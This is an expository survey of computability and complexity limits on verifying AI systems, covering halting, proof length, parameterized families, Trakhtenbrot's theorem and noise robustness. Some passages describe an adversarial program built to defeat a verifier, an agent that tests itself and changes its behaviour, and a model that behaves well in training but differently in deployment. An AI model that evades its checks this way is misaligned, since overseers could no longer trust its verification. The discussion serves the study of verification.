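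Sipser's *Halting space-bounded computations* (1980) does without the counter by searching backwards from the final configuration. For instance, to check whether the two-unit network reaches (1,1) from (0,0), the checker starts at (1,1) and looks for the states that lead to it. These are (1,2), (2,2) and (2,1), and the only state before (2,1) is (1,1) itself. The search never finds (0,0), so the network does not reach (1,1) from there. To return from a branch, the checker runs the machine one step forward, so it does not need to store the path. For a Turing machine, which changes only a little of its tape at each step, this takes hardly more memory than the machine itself uses. By the adversary argument, no checker can use much less.

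Systems that receive input while they run are harder to check, because the checker has to search a graph of possible runs. Savitch's method needs about $B^2$ bits for this. For a system with one gigabyte of memory, that is 8 billion gigabytes, so the best-known general method does need a much bigger computer here. The memory needed is still far below $2^B$ bits, and it falls sharply if all the input arrives at the start, because the checker can then try the inputs one after another and reuse the same memory. For the deterministic language model with 1,000-token prompts, the checker would need less than a megabyte for the current prompt and the window, in addition to what the model needs to run, though it would still have to go through every prompt.

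The endless series of computers is less troubling than it sounds. If each checker has twice as much memory as the one below it, the checker ten levels above a one-gigabyte system has about a terabyte. We also don't need the series in order to trust the simple checker. It is a few lines of code, and the repeated-configuration argument is a short proof that it works for every $B$, so no larger machine has to search through all its states.

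### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose that designers build AI systems from components with proven properties and require every system to halt, rather than concluding that safe AI is impossible. A feed-forward network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has $L$ bits, a verifier can run it on all $2^L$ inputs and have the judge check every output.

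Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative, which is to run the judge while the system is in use. A filter passes on each output that the judge accepts and replaces any other with a harmless default. This works even for the adversary, provided the adversary halts, because the filter blocks its unacceptable output. Nobody has to predict what the model will do. It is still difficult to write a correct judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, and to prevent harm that results from a series of individually acceptable outputs.

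An agent that calls a model repeatedly may never halt, even if each call does. Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter that forces the agent into a final state, or into a small set of final states that it cannot leave. They suggest about $2^5$ such states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. They accept that limited memory already makes real computers decidable in theory, but want the limit on running time to be tractable, "such as $2^{80}$ rather than $2^{1,000,000}$". A machine with one megabit of memory, the same size as Minsky's example, has $2^{1,000,000}$ states.

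As the table shows, $2^{80}$ steps are far too many for a single run. They are less unrealistic as a total for many separate runs, because a billion processors each running a billion steps a second would finish in two weeks. A real time limit for an agent would have to be much lower than either number.

The limit also has to be a fixed number. Melo and colleagues write that making halting decidable makes other properties decidable too, but for programs that accept inputs of any length, it is not enough that they always halt. Take any program P and write a new program that reads a number $n$, runs P for $n$ steps, and does something harmful only if P has stopped by then. The new program halts on every input. Yet it is harmful for some input exactly when P halts, so no algorithm can decide whether such programs are safe. A counter with a fixed limit avoids this. (Gumbau Mezquita has a different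 complaint, that a guarantee for one finite system does not cover systems of every size.)

Another version of the proposal uses rewards. A system receives a reward $R(s)$ for reaching state $s$ and a penalty $C(t)$ that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises the reward minus the penalty. Melo and colleagues warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its designers specified, which would not affect a counter outside the model.

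The halting requirement helps with agents by shortening each run that a verifier must consider, but it does not reduce the number of inputs. Checking a feed-forward network is NP-complete even though the network always halts. Melo and colleagues state that decidability does not make verification tractable.

### Trained networks as adversaries

The argument shows only that every verifier fails on some program of roughly its own size. Someone writes this program, the adversary, with a particular verifier in mind. Training does not normally produce a network that contains its own verifier, and the argument gives no reason to expect a verifier to fail on ordinary networks.

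Even this failure does little harm to an operator who runs only programs that V has approved. Suppose V is sound, meaning it never returns a wrong answer, but may return "don't know". V cannot return "safe" for D, because D would then be unsafe, and it cannot return "unsafe", because D would then be safe. It must therefore return "don't know" or run forever, and in either case D does nothing unsafe. The operator rejects one harmless program, D, but still runs no harmful ones.

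Agents that can run code come closer to being the adversary. To carry out the whole construction, an agent would need the verifier's code, a complete description of itself, enough memory to run the verifier, and enough time to wait for the verdict. No agent can wait for $2^B$ steps, so none can be an adversary to the exhaustive checker. But an agent that could run a one-hour test on itself could base its behaviour on the result.

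The argument also depends on the order of events, because it starts with a verifier and then constructs a program that defeats it. If developers fix the system before choosing the verifier, or give the verifier more memory than the system can obtain, the system no longer contains the verifier.

A system can exploit a weak checker without running it. If it encodes the fact that the checker tries only prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, it can behave well on those and badly on longer ones. This takes a few bits of memory and no self-reference. Melo and colleagues describe a similar possibility, a model that does what its developers want during training and something else in deployment. Such a model can pass any test that it can tell apart from real use. A verifier that covers every permitted input would catch it, because those inputs include the ones it will meet in deployment.

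### True statements with very long proofs

A proof can avoid a long search, but it may be long itself. Logicians have studied how long proofs are for statements that a finite search could settle. Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms such as ZF or Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers). For each number $n$, let $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ be the statement that no proof in T of length at most $n$ leads to a contradiction. There are finitely many candidate proofs up to that length, so an algorithm can check them all.

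*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what is known about the length of proofs of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ in T. Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound of $n^{\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness proof to a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof in T of length at most $n$". If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and T could refute it by checking that proof, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the sentence is true and every proof of it in T is longer than $n$. For example, $n=10^{30}$ can be written in 31 digits, but the shortest proof of the sentence is longer than $10^{30}$. The sentence has a short derivation from $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$, so $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ needs a long proof too.

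Pudlák proved a polynomial upper bound, in $n$, on the length of the shortest proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ for a wide class of theories $T$ that includes Peano arithmetic and ZF. The short proof uses an invariant, as program verifiers do, instead of checking the candidates one by one. A proof of limited length can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and $T$ can define truth for such formulas. $T$ can then prove that the axioms are true, that each rule of inference preserves truth, and that a contradiction is not true.

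The result applies to a finite version of Aaronson's machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, trying only proofs of length at most $n$. Its memory grows linearly with $n$ and its running time exponentially. If ZF is consistent, the machine never finds a contradiction, and ZF can prove this with a proof of length polynomial in $n$. The proof is therefore short compared with the number of states, but exponentially long compared with the program's text, which only has to include the digits of $n$.

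The length of the proof also depends on the axioms. If a stronger theory proves that T is consistent, it can prove $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ by substituting the number $n$, with a proof whose length is proportional to the number of digits in $n$. But this convinces only someone who already trusts the stronger theory. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is some theory T such that the lengths of the shortest proofs of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ in S are not bounded by any polynomial in $n$. Proving this conjecture would also prove that P differs from NP.

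T probably has to be much stronger than S for this. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that Peano arithmetic still has polynomial-length proofs when T is Peano arithmetic plus a weakened statement of its own consistency.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains what the conjectured bounds would mean for a mathematician who, somewhat like Zeilberger, accepts only finite statements as meaningful. Any proof she could read in her own weak system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so it might not persuade her that searching for a contradiction was pointless.

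None of these results gives a minimum proof length for the safety of a particular AI system. They describe how proof lengths grow with $n$, and Friedman's bound does not fix a useful value of $\varepsilon$. Any single true statement can be proved in one line by adding it as an axiom, although this gives no reason to believe it. The hard statements in these results are about formal proofs, and nobody has shown that the safety of a trained network is such a statement.

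A more direct limit follows from the NP-completeness of checking feed-forward networks. Many complexity theorists believe that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. If they are right, no proof system with quickly checkable proofs has a polynomial-length safety proof for every safe network. But any particular safe network may have a short proof.

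## One machine or machines of every size

For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct. The safety of one particular network is therefore decidable, even if the network has unlimited memory.

The same holds for a single Turing machine on a single input. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and halt if it finds one. The hypothesis now has a proof, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), so the program never halts. Whether it halts was decidable even before the proof, because an algorithm that just prints "runs forever" was already correct, although nobody could tell that it was.

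Both sides of the dispute tend to overlook that the safety of a single AI is decidable whether or not the AI has finitely many states. Finiteness matters only if one procedure has to work for infinitely many systems, or for infinitely many inputs to one system. The dispute therefore depends on which class of questions a verifier has to answer.

### One model with two windows

Suppose a company serves a language model with a context window of 128,000 tokens and later raises the limit to a million. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible full windows rises from $10^{640{,}000}$ to $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$. Verifying the model on every text of up to 128,000 tokens establishes nothing about its behavior on a prompt of 200,000. If the company also changed how the model encodes positions, the earlier result may not hold even for prompts that fit the old window.

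In Cui and colleagues' terms, these are two fixed systems, and a verifier can in principle check both. It can also check every window length from one to a million, because that list is finite.

The task is different if the company wants a single certificate to cover every window length it might ever offer, because that is a scaling family with infinitely many members. Step 4 of the objection still applies to each member. But a verifier that checks window lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on stops only if it finds an unsafe one, so it will run forever if they are all safe.

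No method that avoids checking the members one by one works for every family. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) gives a short proof. For any two-counter program, the proof builds a series of systems in which system $n$ runs the program for at most $n$ steps. If the program has not halted by then, the system enters a state called Loop and stays there. The unsafe state is Halt.

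The counter program that counts up to two and back down halts after nine steps, so systems 1 to 8 are safe and all later ones are unsafe. If line 3 is INC(0) instead, the program never halts and every system is safe. Anyone can check system $n$ by running it for $n$ steps. But an algorithm that determined, for every program, whether all its systems are safe would solve the halting problem. Whether every system in a series is safe is therefore undecidable "even if all concrete problem instances are decidable".

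Li and Wang's theorem leads to the same conclusion for language models. They showed how to build, for any Turing machine, a transformer of constant size that simulates the machine on a tape as long as the transformer's context window. Suppose this transformer starts with a blank tape, outputs a forbidden token if the simulated machine halts, and stops without outputting it if the tape runs out. Then the transformer outputs the forbidden token at some window length exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether it is safe at all window lengths.

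A proof about one design can still cover every size. The invariant for the modified counter program does not contain $n$, so one proof shows that every system in the series is safe.

### A crowd of finite machines

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, because a communication protocol should work for any number of computers. In "Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems" (1986), Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such design, whether it is correct for all numbers of components.

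*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza 2014) sketches a proof that resembles the PSPACE-hardness proof for recurrent networks. Each square of a Turing machine's tape is represented by a copy of a small finite-state program, called a process, where the network proof uses a block of neurons. The processes exchange messages with their left and right neighbours, so a crowd of $N$ processes can simulate the machine on a tape of $N$ squares. If the machine accepts its input, it uses finitely many squares, and a crowd with that many processes reaches the accepting state. If the machine never accepts, no crowd of any size reaches that state.

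The same is true of the recurrent network. Reachability is decidable for a given number of blocks $S$, but it is undecidable whether the network is safe for every $S$.

Some families are easier to verify because they have a cutoff, a size beyond which no new kind of error appears. A verifier only has to check the systems up to that size. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues describe an example in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, in which processes form a ring and pass around a token that carries no information. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found cutoffs between 2 and 5 for such rings, depending on the property. Checking a few very small rings therefore settles whether the property holds for a ring of a million processes. If the token can carry a value, the problem becomes undecidable, even when the token moves in only one direction.

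Esparza's proof also requires each process to have an identity, such as a number, so that it can find its neighbours. If the processes are anonymous and communicate by broadcasting to everyone, an algorithm can decide, for all crowd sizes at once, whether any process can ever reach an unsafe state. This is possible partly because adding processes cannot prevent a danger. If five processes can bring one of them into the unsafe state, then six can too, because the original five can make the same moves. The algorithm can therefore work backwards from the unsafe state, keeping only the smallest dangerous crowds at each stage, and a general theorem guarantees that this search ends.

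The computation required can still be enormous. Esparza reports that the worst-case time for broadcasting crowds grows faster than any primitive recursive function, including a tower of exponents $2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot^{2}}}}$ with $n$ levels. If the processes instead share a variable that they can lock, as the threads of a program often do, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

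Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and who knows whom. A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects using "for all" and "there is", for example "everyone knows someone". An algorithm can check whether a sentence is true in any one finite structure by going through all its objects.

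The proof treats the record of a halting computation as a finite structure. The original counter program, for example, passes through ten configurations before it stops. The objects can be the numbers 0 to 9, which serve both as moments in time and as counter values. The relations give the order of the numbers, the program line at each moment, and the value of each counter at each moment. A first-order sentence can then state all the conditions for a correct record of a halting run:

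- The numbers stand in a line with a first element.
- At the first moment, the program is on line 0 and both counters are zero.
- If the program is on line 0 at some moment and counter 0 has the value $v$, then at the next moment it is on line 1, counter 0 has the value after $v$, and counter 1 is unchanged. Similar conditions describe the other lines.
- At some moment the program is on the STOP line.

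The structure with ten objects satisfies this sentence. If line 3 is INC(0), no finite structure satisfies the corresponding sentence, because such a structure would have to contain a halting run of a program that never halts. In general, the sentence for a program is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. Its negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the program runs forever, so an algorithm for Trakhtenbrot's problem would solve the halting problem.

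It follows that no algorithm can compute, for every sentence about finite structures, a cutoff (a size up to which checking is enough). If one could, a verifier could decide any such sentence by testing the finitely many structures up to that size. Particular families, such as token rings, do have cutoffs.

*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) gives a computer-checked proof that the theorem holds even when the vocabulary is a single relation between pairs of objects, such as "knows". The proof starts from an undecidable puzzle about matching strings instead of the halting problem.

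An algorithm can list all the sentences that are false in some finite structure by testing every sentence on every finite structure, but no algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) concludes that no reasonable system of proof rules captures truth in all finite structures. Such a system does exist for truth in all structures, finite and infinite, so in this respect the restriction to finite structures makes the problem harder.

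### Does a certificate have to cover all finite hardware?

Gumbau Mezquita relies on this theorem in his reply to Melo and colleagues. He argues that an advanced AI needs a guarantee "across all possible finite hardware configurations", which no algorithm can provide in general.

Many certificates do not have to cover machines of every size. A hospital that runs one model on known servers with a window of 128,000 tokens needs a guarantee for that system. Its patients' safety does not depend on how the same software would behave with a thousand times as much memory. If the hospital buys larger servers, it can ask for a new certificate.

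Gumbau Mezquita also treats a guarantee for any family of finite systems as equivalent to one for all finite structures. The token rings are a counterexample, because a verifier can verify the whole infinite family by checking rings of at most five processes. Designers who expect a system to grow can therefore try to make it grow in a way that has a cutoff or preserves an invariant.

Another problem with his formal statement is its claim that it is undecidable whether an agent $M$ satisfies a specification $\phi$ on all finite hardware. If $M$ and $\phi$ are fixed, this is a single yes-or-no question, which is decidable because either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct. The claim makes sense only if the verifier has to handle infinitely many agents or specifications. Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not show that any particular design lacks a proof that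 it is safe at every size.

His argument does apply when developers want a general tool that certifies designs in advance for any amount of growth. Such a tool might approve language models for all future context window sizes, or agents for any amount of rented storage. No algorithm can do this correctly for all designs.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita demands a guarantee for all sizes mainly because an advanced AI might modify itself. He represents self-modification as a function $\Phi$ that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its next version. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that for certain functions $\Phi$, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe.

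From this he infers that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even when the present version is known to be safe. The inference fails in his own example, where "safe" means that a program produces an output for every input. The next version produces no output for any input except 0, so it is always unsafe, and an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct. The original problem is undecidable because the verifier does not know whether the present version is safe.

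Another example does support his conclusion. In it, a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and the next version does on input 0 what the present version does on input 1. A safe program can run any computation on input 1, so no algorithm can determine, for every safe program, what it does on that input.

Both examples involve programs with unlimited memory. If a system can rewrite itself but has only $B$ bits for its code and data together, its code is part of its configuration, like the weights of a network that continues to train. The system still has at most $2^B$ configurations, including those of all its later versions, so a search for reachable unsafe states covers every modification it can make. The search may take far too long, but it does not require a guarantee for all sizes. Such a guarantee becomes necessary when a system can also acquire more memory, for example by copying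 itself to larger computers, and nobody has fixed a limit in advance.

### Chess and the limits of hardness results

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that even one finite system can be intractable to check. He writes that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. But that assumption is only known to rule out polynomial-time procedures. An algorithm that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps grows faster than any polynomial but is still sub-exponential, and nobody has shown that P ≠ PSPACE would exclude one. For $n=1{,}000$, it takes about $10^{30}$ steps, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

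Ruling it out takes a stronger assumption. For NP-complete problems, researchers often used the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve logical formulas with $n$ variables and three parts per clause grows at least as fast as $c^n$ for some $c>1$. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models disproved this hypothesis in 2026. PSPACE-complete problems might still need exponential time, but that would be a further assumption.

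His illustration is chess, which he describes as PSPACE-complete on boards of size $N\times N$. The correct answer depends on how the rules deal with very long games. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, review the known results:

| Rule for long games on an $N\times N$ board | Deciding whether a player can force a win |
|---|---|
| Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
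| No limit | EXP-complete |
| No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete |

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the result for games without a limit. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) explains that they constructed chess positions that imitate a game about logical formulas, with queens representing the values of variables. White can force a win in such a position exactly when the first player can win the formula game. Since P differs from EXP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves this version of chess. Gumbau Mezquita says that whether an efficient algorithm exists depends on whether P equals PSPACE, but this is right only for the version with a polynomial draw rule.

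The ban on repeated positions guarantees that every game ends, but it makes the problem harder. Whether a move is legal then depends on all earlier positions, so a solver must track the history as well as the board. Bläser and Czerner proved a similar result for Go when the input includes a small circuit that identifies the positions that have already occurred.

None of these theorems applies to the ordinary 64-square board. The number of chess positions is finite, about $10^{44}$ by Gumbau Mezquita's figure. A billion processors, each checking a billion positions a second, would take about $3\times10^{18}$ years to check them all.

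But a game can have a huge number of positions and still be easy to solve. In one form of nim, two players take turns removing any number of stones from one of two heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With up to $10^{30}$ stones in each heap, there are about $10^{60}$ positions, far more than in chess. The winning strategy is to make the heaps equal with every move. The results on larger boards are evidence that ordinary chess has no such shortcut, but they do not prove it.

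### Applying the objection to intractability

Complexity theorems are also about infinite families. A problem is PSPACE-hard because of how it behaves as its inputs grow, just as a problem is undecidable because no algorithm handles all its instances. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, Stockmeyer and Meyer point out that both kinds of theorem face the objection that we only care about inputs up to a certain length in the real world. A finite automaton can store a table of the answers for all such inputs in its states and give each answer as soon as it has read the question. If the only question is whether one system has one property, the table has just one entry.

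Someone who rejects undecidability theorems because they do not apply to one finite machine therefore cannot consistently call verifying that machine "PSPACE-hard" or, in the same technical sense, "intractable". Yodaiken's first thesis, that a decidable problem can be infeasible for any physical computer, has the same difficulty if the problem is a single question. A computer can always print the right answer quickly, although finding out which answer is right may be infeasible.

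The five-step argument can avoid the inconsistency. Its fourth step concerns the class of all finite automata, and a defender can say that the problem is decidable for this class, but PSPACE-complete for systems with succinct descriptions. Both claims are about the same infinite class. The inconsistency arises only if the defender considers a single machine when discussing undecidability and a growing family when discussing complexity.

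### Hardness at a fixed size

A claim that checking a system of a certain size is infeasible requires actual numbers. The simplest way to get them is to count the steps a particular method takes. The exhaustive checker may need $2^{80}$ steps for a machine with 80 bits of memory. This count is exact, but a different method may need far fewer steps, as the progress on the collision-avoidance networks showed.

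A better growth rate may also make no difference at practical sizes. The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis has a better growth rate than many researchers thought possible. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the standard method of today's SAT solvers.

A lower bound is more informative because it applies to every method. The adversary argument gives one for memory, showing that no verifier that uses at most a gigabyte can be right about every program that uses a gigabyte and a few more bits. This bound does not depend on any growth rate, and the class of programs is finite if their length is also limited.

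To measure time and hardware together, theorists count the gates in a circuit, where each gate combines two bits into one. This count includes any answer table, since the table has to be built into the circuit. About $2^n/n$ gates are enough to compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ input bits, and a counting argument shows that most functions need nearly that many.

In 1974 Stockmeyer and Meyer used this measure to prove a lower bound for a decidable problem, that of determining whether sentences about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers are true. The sentences are written in a logic called WS1S, which is closely connected to finite automata. A circuit that correctly decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols must have more than $10^{125}$ gates. Even if each gate were as small as a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe. The same bound holds for sentences of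 614 symbols even if the circuit can use random bits and be wrong up to a third of the time.

The proof relies on the fact that a short sentence in this logic can describe a function that needs an enormous circuit. If a small circuit could decide all such sentences, fixing most of its input bits would give a small circuit that computes the function, which is impossible.

The theorem means that there can be a finite class of questions that no physical device could answer in full. It does not apply to a single sentence, because a circuit with one gate can output that sentence's answer. WS1S is also far harder than the problems that verifiers of fixed systems face. Albert Meyer showed in 1972 that no fixed number of nested exponentials can bound the time needed to decide it.

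For problems in NP, such as checking one pass through a feed-forward network, the known bounds are much weaker. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n*, proved that an explicitly defined function of $n$ bits needs about $3.1n$ gates. The previous record was slightly above $3n$. At the time, nobody could prove that any function in NP needs as many as $10n$ gates. For a network with a 2-megabyte description, or 16 million bits, a bound of $3.1n$ would be about 50 million gates, far fewer than the transistors in an ordinary phone.

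A company that says it is infeasible to verify its 128,000-token model is therefore making a claim about the methods it knows. The claim may well be right, but PSPACE-hardness does not establish it, so the company needs evidence about that model and those methods.

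## Rounding and noise: when undecidability depends on exact numbers

The precision version of the finite-state objection is that the undecidability proofs for recurrent networks rely on more digits than any real system has. Hardware rounds every number, and physical quantities such as voltages are never exact.

### A stack inside one number

Siegelmann and Sontag's network represents a Turing machine's tape as two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for the rest. A stack is a list that changes only at its top, where the network can add (push) or remove (pop) a symbol. When the head moves, the network pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other.

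Each stack is a single number $q$, which is 0 if the stack is empty. To push the symbol $b$, which is 0 or 1, the network computes

$$q' = \frac{q}{4}+\frac{2b+1}{4}.$$

In base 4, this moves every digit one place to the right and puts a new digit at the front, which is 1 for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1.

| Operation | $q$ | In base 4 | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | empty |
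| Push 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Push 0 | 7/16 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |
| Push 1 | 55/64 | 0.313 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Pop | 7/16 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |

To pop a symbol, the network must first read it. The value of $q$ is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2 if the top symbol is 0, and at least 3/4 if it is 1. The top symbol is therefore $b=\mathrm{clip}(4q-2)$, where clip replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute this, because $\mathrm{clip}(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$. For $q=55/64$, $4q-2$ is 23/16, so $b=1$. The network then removes the symbol by computing $4q-(2b+1)=55/16-3=7/16$.

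The code uses only the digits 1 and 3 to leave a gap between 1/2 and 3/4. With ordinary binary digits, a stack with 0 on top and a stack with 1 on top could both have values arbitrarily close to 1/2. Neurons compute continuous functions, so they could not reliably distinguish them.

Each symbol takes two bits, so a number with 32 bits after the binary point can hold 16 symbols, and the 17th push would need 34 bits. The usual 32-bit floating-point format has only 24 significant bits, enough for 12 symbols. If the hardware cuts off the extra bits, the symbol at the bottom of the stack is lost. Rounding to the nearest number can do more damage. If all 17 symbols are 1s, $q$ should be $1-1/4^{17}$, but the nearest number with 32 bits is 1. Popping a symbol then gives $4-3=1$ again, so the network keeps reading 1s and never reaches the bottom of the stack.

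More bits only postpone this. A tape with a million symbols needs two million bits, divided between the two stacks.

Noise has a similar effect because each pop multiplies $q$ by four, along with any error in it. An error of one millionth grows to 0.26 after nine pops, which is more than the gap between the two symbols, so the network may misread the tenth symbol. An analogue circuit with this much noise could not use a longer stack even if it never rounded anything.

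### What it means for a system to be robust

Research on hybrid systems produced a more general form of this argument. These systems combine continuous change with sudden switches, as when a room's temperature rises or falls depending on whether the heating is on. Reachability is undecidable for many classes of hybrid systems, yet some verification tools worked well in practice. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, describe a folklore conjecture that undecidability requires extreme sensitivity to small disturbances and never occurs in "real" systems. Martin Fränzle proved a result of this kind for one model of hybrid systems in 1999, and Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, did so for several others.

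Let $f$ be the rule that takes each state $x$ to the next state $f(x)$. With noise $\varepsilon$, the next state can be any state less than $\varepsilon$ away from $f(x)$, and the error can differ at every step. Noise never removes a possible run, because the error may be zero. A system is robust if, whenever it cannot reach a state $y$ from a state $x$ without noise, there is some $\varepsilon>0$ such that it still cannot reach $y$ from $x$ with noise $\varepsilon$.

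For example, suppose that the state is a number between 0 and 1 and that each step halves it. Starting from 1/2, the exact system goes to 1/4, then 1/8, and never reaches 0.9 or 0. If noise can shift each result by up to 0.1, the system still cannot reach 0.9, because every step from 1/2 or below leads to a number of at most 0.35. But it can reach 0 with any amount of noise, however small, because repeated halving eventually brings the state closer to 0 than the size of the noise. Halving is therefore not a robust system, even though small noise does not change whether it can reach 0.9.

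Small errors can also add up. If a system is supposed to stay where it is but each step can be off by up to 0.001, it can drift from 0 to 1 in little more than 1,000 steps. The system is not robust, because it can eventually drift anywhere, however small the noise is.

### Deciding reachability for robust systems

The proof by Asarin and Bouajjani contains an algorithm for systems whose states lie in a bounded region and whose rule $f$ increases distances by at most some fixed factor. The algorithm runs two searches in parallel. One computes the exact run from $x$ and stops if it reaches $y$. The other looks for a proof that $y$ is unreachable, using finite automata that approximate the system more and more closely.

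To build such an automaton, the algorithm chooses a small number $\delta$ and divides the region into cubes of side length $\delta$. It draws an arrow from a cube $V$ to a cube $W$ if $f$ takes some point of $V$ to a point less than $\delta$ away from $W$. Every step the system can make with noise $\delta$ follows one of these arrows. If no path leads from the cube containing $x$ to the cube containing $y$, $y$ is unreachable. If there is a path, the algorithm halves $\delta$ and tries again.

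In the halving example with start 1/2 and target 0.9, $\delta=1/4$ is small enough. The "cubes" are then four intervals, and 0.9 lies in the one from 3/4 to 1. Halving a number between 0 and 1 never gives more than 1/2, so no arrow leads into that interval. The four-state automaton therefore proves that the original system, which has infinitely many states, never reaches 0.9 from 1/2.

With 0 as the target, every graph has a path, because the leftmost interval contains both 0 and all the later states of the run. The exact run never reaches 0, so neither search ends. On questions without a margin, the algorithm may fail to answer, but it never gives a wrong answer.

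If the system is robust, one of the two searches always stops. The graphs contain some moves that the exact system cannot make, but Asarin and Bouajjani show that every path in a graph is a possible run with noise $C\delta$, where the constant $C$ depends only on the number of coordinates and on how much $f$ can increase distances. If the system cannot reach $y$ with noise $\varepsilon$, the graphs contain no path to $y$ once $C\delta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$.

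Asarin and Bouajjani leave open how to recognise a robust system from its description. In practice an engineer can avoid this problem by fixing $\delta$ in advance and running a single graph search. The search always ends, and it proves either that noise $\delta$ cannot bring the system to $y$ or that noise $C\delta$ can. In the second case the exact system might still be safe, but nobody should rely on that if the real components have errors of that size.

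Blanc and Bournez describe the same condition in terms of proofs. A system is robust exactly when every unreachable target has an invariant with a margin. Such an invariant is a set of states that contains the start but not the target and that the system cannot leave even with noise $\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon>0$. In the example, the numbers from 0 to 0.6 form such a set for $\varepsilon=0.3$, because halving them gives at most 0.3.

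This argument for decidability does not depend on the system having finitely many states, so it also applies to analogue devices and physical processes that a network controls.

### Precision as a measure of memory

The less noise a system can tolerate, the larger the graph a verifier has to search. With three coordinates between 0 and 1 and cubes with sides of $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth, there are $2^{60}$ cubes, more than a billion billion. But 60 bits are enough to identify each cube, and Savitch's method can search the graph without listing it.

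Blanc and Bournez use this to prove that reachability is in PSPACE for systems that tolerate noise of $2^{-p(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits and $p$ is a polynomial. They assume that $f$ is easy enough to compute. Conversely, every problem in PSPACE corresponds to a system of this kind. The number of bits of precision that matter therefore plays the same role as the number of tape squares in a Turing machine. Blanc and Bournez also prove a similar result for polynomial time, in which they replace the assumption about precision with one about the length of runs.

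Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, shows that reachability is also PSPACE-hard for such systems under additional assumptions. For systems over the real numbers, the proof uses a version of PSPACE for inputs with infinitely many digits. Reachability is also PSPACE-complete for recurrent networks of fixed precision, so in the worst case, verifying a system with noise is no easier than verifying one with limited memory.

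### Noise that does not help

The theorem applies only to answers with a margin, and noise alone does not guarantee one. Asarin and Bouajjani show this with a system that simulates a Turing machine and has an extra coordinate, called height, that starts at 2. In the exact system, the height never changes. If the machine halts, the run ends. If the height falls to 1, the system jumps to the target.

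With noise 0.001, the height can drift from 2 to 1 in about 1,000 steps, so the system can reach the target if the machine is still running by then. Less noise means a slower drift, so if the machine halts, sufficiently small noise will not bring the height down in time. The target is therefore reachable with every nonzero amount of noise exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide this for all machines. When the machine runs forever, the system is not robust, because the exact system never reaches the target but any amount of noise makes it reachable.

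Henzinger and Raskin, in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), reply to the conjecture more directly. They study timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks that read a sequence of events and the times at which they occur. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether a given timed automaton accepts every such sequence. That proof represents the value of a counter by the number of events within one unit of time, and requires each event to recur exactly one unit later. If the counter is 2, for instance, events might occur at 0.3 and 0.6, and again at 1.3 and 1.6. An event at 1.301 instead of 1.3 would violate this requirement, so researchers hoped that undecidability would disappear in a model that ignores tiny differences in timing.

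Henzinger and Raskin replace each event with a pair of events that mark the start and end of an interval. If one pair occurs at 0.3 and 0.4, the next must lie strictly between 1.3 and 1.4, for example at 1.32 and 1.38. The record stays valid if any of these times shifts slightly. The problem therefore remains undecidable even if automata can accept only whole bundles of similar sequences. They also prove that reachability remains undecidable for rectangular automata, whose variables can change at any rate within a given range.

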